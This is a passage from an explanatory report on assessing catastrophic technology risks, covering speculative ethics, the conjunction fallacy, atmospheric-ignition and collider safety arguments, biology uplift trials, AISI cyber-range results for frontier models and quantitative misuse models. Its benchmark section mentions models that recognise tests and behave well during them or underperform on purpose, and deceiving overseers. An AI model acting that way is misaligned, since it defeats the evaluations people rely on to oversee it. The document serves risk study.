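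The tests also show that a one-sided scenario is fair when the question is what to explore. Bales deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI strengthens cyber defence more than attack, because he wants to study the cases that go most wrong. Someone who used his scenario to argue against building AI would have to account for that possibility.

Hansson gives more weight to a possibility if it is novel, if its effects have no limits in space or time, or if it interferes with a complex system in balance. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) combines these criteria and the two tests in a five-step procedure. The analyst collects possibilities that point in different directions, checks whether science can refute them or make them more specific, applies the two tests, and judges how serious the remaining possibilities are. Finally, the analyst looks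 for a decision that people could still defend in retrospect.

An analyst also has to remove scenarios from consideration when the evidence counts against them. Sometimes the science settles the matter quickly. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would convert all the water on Earth into more of itself. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. Other fears persist despite the evidence. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, recalls that biologists suspended some experiments with modified DNA in July 1974, then agreed on safeguards in February 1975 and resumed. He argues that massive evidence has since supported the decision to resume, yet some activists still describe genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects.

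### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann's main objection is that after someone raises a possibility, people sometimes start treating it as a fact and demanding action now. It is legitimate to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But in some debates this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, even though nobody has shown that the treatment is coming.

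One of his examples comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants. In 2002, paralysed patients could use an implant to send a computer 2 bits of information a minute. A few years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that picking out letters by concentrating hard was not an early form of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. The forecast was too early but not absurd. In 2023, two American research groups reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. But Nordmann was right about the mechanism, since these implants decoded patients' attempts to speak.

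He also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to immortality have less for problems that already exist. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, and King, Whitaker and Jones summarise her argument in *Speculative Ethics*. Roache argues that people ought to work out which speculative futures may bring great harm or great good, so that they can avoid the harm and pursue the good. They have to do this before those futures arrive, because if they wait until a problem is imminent, science will develop without moral guidance. She also denies that a low probability is reason enough to ignore something. A rescue team, for example, will search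 for a child trapped in a cave even if it will probably not find the child alive.

King and colleagues accept that some remote possibilities deserve attention, but point out that this does not identify which ones, and that nobody can examine them all. Roache had cited a lawsuit that sought to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, from destroying the Earth. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, but not that they were right to. Banning everything with a non-zero chance of causing an immense catastrophe would mean banning chemistry, since a new compound might conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

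*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses the same worry about its principle that a larger disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. It argues that the worry doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Carlsmith's six claims, for example, yield 5%. But a claimed probability is only as credible as the pathway behind it, so the dispute continues over whether the pathway is plausible.

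Nordmann's objection works as a rule about inference. Anyone who moves from "if" to "then" still needs evidence for the "if". It does not work as a rule about what to study, because nobody can tell how remote a possibility is without examining it. Nordmann's examples of incredible futures include human-level AI by 2050. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should consider it because they could not rule it out. Bostrom's inference was weak, since it also applies to reviving frozen corpses. But the subject was worth considering, and companies and governments now plan for it.

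The remaining dispute is mostly about how much time to spend on a scenario. King and colleagues would focus on the possibilities that are most morally significant and most likely, which already involves weighing stakes against probability, as Roache wants. An afternoon's check can show whether a scenario deserves a month of work, but the check needs technical facts. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, finds speculation useful for developing theories but of little help with practical problems, because it often leaves out the scientific details those problems depend on.

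### Why detailed stories convince

A scenario has to be detailed for anyone to check it, but the detail also makes it seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. In one experiment, they asked a group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

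This cannot be right, because every future with both events in it is also a future with a suspension. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension of relations, so the longer story made more sense to them. But a spy scandal or a crisis in Berlin could also have led to a suspension, and the question about the suspension alone covered those cases too.

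An analyst can still use detailed scenarios to find things to check, but not to judge how likely the harm is. It helps to estimate the likelihood of the broad event before reading any story about it. It also helps to think in counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% made this mistake.

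The analyst can also remove details that aren't necessary for the harm. In the earlier hospital scenario, the fake email appears to come from a supplier, but one that appeared to come from a patient or the tax office would work as well. The supplier makes the scenario vivid, but the estimate should cover all such emails. Similarly, refuting one scenario doesn't show that the harm is unlikely. A hospital that has blocked fake supplier emails may still be almost as vulnerable to ransom gangs. Writing a second scenario that leads to the same harm by a different route helps the analyst avoid making the estimate too narrow or dismissing the risk too soon.

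### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, while American physicists were discussing how to build an atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that one would ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen nuclei fused. The energy released by fusion would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction would spread around the world.

In the 1946 Los Alamos report LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller tested whether the reaction could keep itself going. Very hot air loses energy as radiation, so the reaction spreads only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate close to the highest that the size of the nuclei would allow. Even at that rate, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

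The energy balance settled the question, and the much larger explosions of later years were consistent with it. The argument is strong because it made a pessimistic assumption about the fusion rate, so a better measurement would probably only have made the danger look smaller. The report still described its argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and it recommended further work. It was finished a year after the first nuclear test, so the people who approved that test had relied on earlier calculations, notably by Hans Bethe.

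An ordinary best estimate failed in a later test. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo explosion of 1954, which released the energy of 15 megatons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers at Los Alamos understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. A worst-case calculation can also fail by leaving out a reaction, but it has more room for error in the reactions it includes.

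### Grey goo

In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described another way technology could destroy the world. Someone builds a microscopic machine that can assemble copies of itself from the material around it. The machine escapes, and its copies multiply until they have turned the living world into "grey goo".

One can test this story at several steps, including the spread of the machines. In 2000, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that machines able to consume the living world in less than about twenty months would noticeably heat the planet. The heat would give people a chance to detect the machines, but would not itself prevent the disaster.

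Drexler himself revised an earlier step. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing at this scale does not require self-replicating machines, because small factories with their parts fixed in place could do it. King and colleagues report that he concluded a ban on self-replicating machines could therefore avoid the danger.

The evidence in this case was a design, and it settled less than the calculation about the atmosphere did. It removed the reason to expect grey goo as an accident of ordinary manufacturing, but did not show that a self-replicating machine is impossible or that nobody would build one deliberately. The scenario became one of misuse rather than accident, so the analyst would have to identify someone with the motive and skill to build the machine despite a ban.

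By then, the story was spreading on its own. Drexler wished he had never coined the term, and complained that the old fears were interfering with current research. King and colleagues suspect that grey goo drew attention away from more substantial questions, such as whether nanoparticles are toxic. On the other hand, someone had to examine the design closely to find out that the dangerous machine was unnecessary.

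### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

Particle accelerators smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started in 2008, people worried that a collision might create something that would destroy the planet. One fear was a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Others were a black hole and a bubble of a more stable kind of vacuum.

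Because the reviewers could not test directly whether such objects exist, they checked whether collisions like these would already have done visible damage. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, many with more energy than any accelerator can produce. They strike the Moon and the stars all the time, but they have not destroyed the Moon.

This argument has a gap, because a strangelet from a cosmic ray would fly off at great speed and might pass through the Moon without effect, whereas one from a head-on collision in an accelerator could be slow enough to stay. Dar and colleagues addressed the gap in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide in open space. Magnetic fields would slow the resulting strangelets, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then destroy the stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how common such strangelets can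 be. Dar and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of RHIC's operation.

Five years after the RHIC particle collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. If collisions often destroyed planets, the only people left to consider the question would be on planets that had survived by luck, and they would see the same evidence as people in a safe universe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of how fast planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. For the same reason, the LHC's years of operation without disaster are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

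Giddings and Mangano's 2008 study of black holes makes three arguments. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. Astronomers observe such stars that are far too old for this to have happened. These observations largely settled the question for physicists because they do not depend on black holes evaporating.

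### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues were not fully satisfied. A safety report calculates the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so the formula for a conditional threat model applies again, with a sound argument in place of true assumptions:

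P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, that the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is one in a thousand, and that the risk of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Making the calculation more impressive hardly helps. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Putting that figure in place of one in a billion would lower the total in the example by about a tenth of one per cent.

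One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet argument has about thirty steps, so an error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

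When the calculated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because there is almost no room for it to fall. At a calculated risk of 50%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The effect is important only for very small calculated risks. Ord and colleagues note that it might move an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, so the formula offers little help to either side in an argument over Carlsmith's 5%.

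The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what it is for the LHC. To show why this matters, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a one in ten thousand chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think anyone who claims it is that low should argue for it.

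But a failed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, but their corrected analysis still gave a very low risk. If an argument fails, the analyst should fall back on whatever else is known about the hazard, including whether anyone has a plausible pathway to the harm. This is why the formula does not imply that we shouldn't drop a pencil. There is no known mechanism by which dropping it would end the world, and as Ord and colleagues point out, holding on to it seems just as likely to do so.

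A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both arguments will fail only one time in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still one in a thousand, the possibility of error adds only one in a billion to the risk. Arguments that share a theory or a data set are less independent, so the layers in the black-hole study give more assurance than three versions of the same calculation would. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

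### A checklist

1. Write out the pathway and mark the steps that the harm cannot do without.
2. Check that people could build the technology, as well as that the laws of nature allow it.
3. Look for an equally plausible benefit, and for an equally plausible route to the same harm without the technology.
4. Estimate the broad harm before reading the detailed story.
5. Test a necessary step under pessimistic assumptions, as LA-602 did with the fusion rate.
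6. Look for places where nature or history has already run the experiment, and ask whether anyone would be around to see a bad result.
7. If the calculated risk is tiny, estimate the chance that the argument is wrong and the risk if it is, and look for an independent argument.
8. Decide in advance which finding would take the scenario off the list or move it to another category.

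## Evidence for the individual steps

People who disagree about a risk are often talking about different parts of it. Suppose two biologists argue about whether AI makes an attack with a laboratory-made virus more likely. One points out that AI models now outscore experts on virology tests. The other has spent years watching students ruin their cell cultures and doubts that a chatbot would have helped. Both could be right, because lab work takes manual skill as well as knowledge.

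A threat model separates the two claims. Someone has to want to carry out the attack, plan it, obtain materials and a laboratory, make the virus and release it. The biologists may find they agree about the planning and disagree only about the laboratory work, which an experiment can test. Murray and colleagues add that such a model shows where the uncertainty is largest, and so which test to run next.

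| Kind of evidence | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Can the AI do this task when someone sets it clearly? | Whether an attacker would get the same help |
| Controlled uplift trial | Do people do this step better with AI than without it? | Other steps, other people and later models |
| Simulated environment | Can an AI system carry out a chain of steps by itself? | How it would fare against defenders who respond |
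| Incident records | How often do attacks happen, and how much damage do they do? | Attacks that nobody reported, and what AI contributed |
| Threat intelligence (information about particular attackers) | Who wants to attack, and how do they usually do it? | Attackers whom nobody is watching |

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists.

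Benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of narrow hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, those estimated to take eight hours or more, on every attempt. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability, because a much better model would get the same score.

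Scores also depend on how testers run the model. AISI limited each of these tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In its larger simulations, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. A low score may therefore reflect a low token limit.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried about models that recognise when someone is testing them. Such a model might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, or do badly on purpose. This matters most for steps that depend on a model's tendencies, such as whether it would deceive its overseers. When a test measures a skill, a model that succeeds has the skill whether or not it recognised the test, provided it had not already seen the answers. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed on purpose.

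Finally, benchmark tasks often differ from the real task. Experts write the questions on biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some questions. Everyone first received four hours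 of training in how to use AI.

The participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

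Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

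Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it should be read with caution, although several alternative models gave similar pooled estimates.

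The participants' records suggest why good test scores did not lead to more finished viruses. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so low use alone probably does not explain the result.

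The trial is good evidence about one step, hands-on laboratory work by beginners, and makes it unlikely that mid-2025 AI had a very large effect on that step. It did not cover obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to carry a single project from start to finish. It also provides little evidence about skilled people. AI might help experienced biologists more, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because they already know much of what it could tell them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI, and developers have released several generations of models since.

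### Later trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for such effects because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. It also notes that researchers in different fields use the word for different questions. The type of task matters at least as much as what the effect is called.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices worked only at a computer on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Hong's participants had the same models, so better AI does not explain why this figure is so much larger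 than 1.4. The two studies measured different things, but the most likely explanation is that AI helps more with analysis than with laboratory work. An analyst could use the larger figure as evidence about planning and the smaller one as evidence about making the virus, but should not apply either to the whole pathway.

The company Reflection ran a trial in 2026 before releasing its model Beam. Twenty participants wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, with no laboratory work. Reflection compared the help they got from Beam with the help from an existing model, Kimi K3, and found no statistically significant difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial does not support that conclusion, because two models that both helped a great deal could also produce equal scores, and a trial of 20 people can easily miss a large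 effect. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A chatbot cannot grow cells, but an AI agent might carry out most of a cyberattack by itself. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the agent tries to take over.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A newer version later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. The newer version also finished a second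 range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These agents began with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. The ranges lacked common security tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The completion rates are therefore evidence about moving through a weakly defended network after a break-in, but very little evidence about breaking in or evading a security team. Failures on a range are also ambiguous because, as The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains, a model may lack the hacking skill, or have it but lose track of a long plan.

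AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the improvement over the older model is too large to attribute to chance.

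Zero Energy narrowed the gap between a cyber range and a defended network, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several remaining differences. Software on the computers looked for attacks automatically, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the runs tested less of the break-in than AISI had intended.

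Other differences suggest that the test may understate the risk. Real networks often contain old, badly maintained systems that Zero Energy lacked, and AISI thinks that a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

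Tests of separate skills suggest which steps remain difficult. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for its predecessor. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Evasion may decide whether an attack on a hospital with a good security team succeeds, and an average over all the skills would hide that. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI defenders to simulated networks to watch for the attacker and respond during the attack. This would test evasion and also account for how better AI helps defenders.

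### The disappearing baseline

Measuring uplift requires knowing how well people perform without AI, and this is getting harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that attacks made without AI will become difficult to identify as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, often in ways outsiders cannot see. Analysts may then have to recruit participants and have them work without AI.

To keep the internet group from using AI, Hong and colleagues had to block it on the participants' devices and on the laboratory's network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, although leaving them out did not change the conclusions. In future trials, people may also do worse without AI than similar people did in 2025, because they have come to rely on it. Measured uplift would then rise even if AI had not become any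 more helpful.

Reflection avoided the problem by comparing Beam with another AI model. This makes sense for a company that wants to know what attackers would gain beyond the tools they already have. But small increases can add up unnoticed. If each of five successive models made an attack 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, the attack would become about 2.5 times as likely to succeed overall, even though every developer could truthfully report that its own model had made little difference.

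One remedy is to keep the old measurements and repeat the same tasks. The 2025 success rate without AI, 5 in 76, could serve as a baseline for a later trial if the tasks and participants are similar. With so few successes, the baseline would still be very uncertain.

### What incident records leave out

Records of real attacks show what attackers do, including in steps that are hard to simulate. In the NCSC's annual report, 88% of the incidents among large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on internet-facing applications, fake emails, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. This is useful evidence about how attackers break in, a step that the AISI ranges mostly omit.

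The number of incidents is harder to interpret. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* says the NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. These figures count the attacks that victims noticed and chose to report, so they may leave out a company that quietly paid a ransom.

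The number of reports can also change while the number of attacks stays the same. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Attackers may well have started using AI much more, but victims may also have become more likely to look for signs of AI, especially after a major attack on a government department. A planned British law would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would probably raise the count again.

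AI's contribution to an attack is also difficult to determine. Jackson and colleagues note that the common databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. An "AI-assisted" attack might also have happened without AI. If a gang used AI to translate an email it could have translated another way, counting the whole attack as uplift would be a mistake.

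Threat intelligence can inform the assumptions a threat model makes about attackers. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An analyst who accepts this would keep the attackers' motives in the model the same and raise the estimated number of attempts.

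### What to conclude from finding nothing

A trial that finds no significant effect should lower an estimate of uplift, but the size of the change depends on how likely the trial was to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated this from the success rate in their internet group. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

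Suppose an analyst started with a 50% belief that AI has no effect, 30% that it doubles the odds and 20% that it triples them. Suppose also that a trial of a useless tool would give a false positive 5% of the time. To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each starting belief by the probability of a non-significant result if that belief were true, then divides each product by their sum so that the updated beliefs add up to 100%.

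| AI's true effect on the odds | Belief before | Chance of a non-significant result | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% | 0.475 | 66% |
| Doubles them | 30% | 64% | 0.192 | 27% |
| Triples them | 20% | 27% | 0.054 | 7% |

The analyst should now think a tripling is much less likely, but has hardly any reason to change their mind about a doubling. The example uses only the fact that the result was not significant. The AI group also had slightly fewer successes, which would lower the estimate further, but it progressed faster on individual steps, which would raise it.

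The updated beliefs apply only to the models in the trial. *Threshold Exceedance Framework* compares two studies from 2024 that found no significant uplift with a later one that reported that Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53. The studies had different designs, so they don't show a clean trend, but they are a good reason not to assume that an old null result holds for a new model.

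Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). Suppose an analyst considers a rate of one attack every two years and a rate of one every fifty equally likely. The probability of two years without an attack is 37% at the higher rate and 96% at the lower one. After two such years, the analyst should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 28%.

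That calculation assumes that people would recognise every attack. If they would recognise only 30% of attacks, the same two quiet years should lower the belief only to 43%. If the AI capability that makes the attack possible has existed for just three months, the belief should fall only to 47%, even with perfect detection.

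## Putting numbers on a pathway

A laboratory trial or a simulated attack gives evidence about one part of a pathway. To estimate how much damage the whole pathway might do, an analyst has to turn that evidence into numbers and combine them. Murray and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline value of each quantity, without AI.
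4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how much each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total risk.

### The misuse formula

For deliberate misuse, the calculation has four factors:

expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

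AI might increase the number of actors by drawing in new attackers, or the number of attempts by letting each gang work faster. It may also help with some of the steps that determine the probability of success but not others.

Suppose that 20 gangs attack a country's hospitals and that each makes 30 attempts a year (all figures here are invented). To succeed, a gang has to get into the network (30%), spread through it (50%) and encrypt the patient records (40%), so the probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%. If AI raises the chance of getting in to 40% and the chance of spreading to 60%, but doesn't change the chance of encryption, the probability of success rises to 9.6%.

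| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 6% | 9.6% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | £500,000 | £550,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | £18 million | £57 million | 3.2 |

The uplift is £39 million a year. The total more than triples even though none of the four factors doubles. Someone who tested only whether AI helps gangs get into the network would have found an improvement from 30% to 40% and might not have worried much.

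### Filling in the two columns

Murray and colleagues fill in the baseline column using historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and then ask a specialist to review the result. They tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers catch large errors, although a test of one person on three numbers is weak evidence.

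Many of the statistics in the cyber study are old, which is an advantage here because they cover the two or three years before attackers used AI widely and so come close to describing a world without it. One fault in the data is that attackers rarely publicise their failures, so it is hard to find out how often an attack fails.

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks as the indicator for the AI column because these are cheap and anyone can rerun them on a new model, whereas the results of an uplift trial apply mainly to the models used in it. The cyber study uses Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Both still left room for higher scores when the researchers chose them. Neither covers tricking people, which is most of what a phishing gang does, so the estimators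 had to extrapolate that skill from scores on technical tasks.

The experts then answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task the AI can solve, how likely is a gang with that AI to get into the network?" Their answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty give a curve from benchmark score to probability. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can read the risk off the curve without consulting the experts again. But this assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, and that a given score will mean the same thing for real attacks next year as it does now.

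### How the experts give their estimates

The researchers use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first make their estimates alone, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. Next, they discuss their reasons as a group and revise their estimates privately. The researchers then combine the revised estimates.

Each estimate has four parts: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two limits. For the chance that a gang with AI gets into a hospital network, an expert might answer 40%, 25%, 60% and "80% confident". Experts tend to be overconfident when asked for a range of a fixed width, and having them choose their own limits first is supposed to reduce this.

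The procedure takes a lot of work. In the cyber study, each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario about ransomware against small companies, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and give a range and reasons for each estimate. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. To save time, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

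Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure a third as large as the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign they could be wrong. Some did, but for others the width of the range had almost no relationship to the disagreement. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Since three of the four factors in the formula are quantities, most of the disagreement about total risk is likely to come from them.

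### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

The £57 million in the table is the product of four best guesses. Suppose the analyst admits that each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, with either error equally likely.

The analyst can now toss a coin for each factor, double the factor for heads or halve it for tails, and multiply the results. Four heads give £912 million, and four tails give less than £4 million. After many rounds of tosses, the average is about £139 million, far above £57 million, because doubling a number changes it by more than halving it does. In 31% of rounds the damage is at least £228 million. This is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer runs it with thousands of draws from smooth probability curves instead of coin tosses.

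Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range for each factor. In every round, they draw one value per factor, all from the same expert's curves, so a pessimist's estimates are combined with each other rather than with other experts' estimates.

The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average damage per year, not how much the damage varies from year to year. As with any expected loss, the average can hide a rare but ruinous year. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates the total risk when rare, extreme losses make up much of it, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. Anyone who wants to know the chance that next year's damage will exceed £1 billion needs that separate model.

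### Nine models of cyberattack

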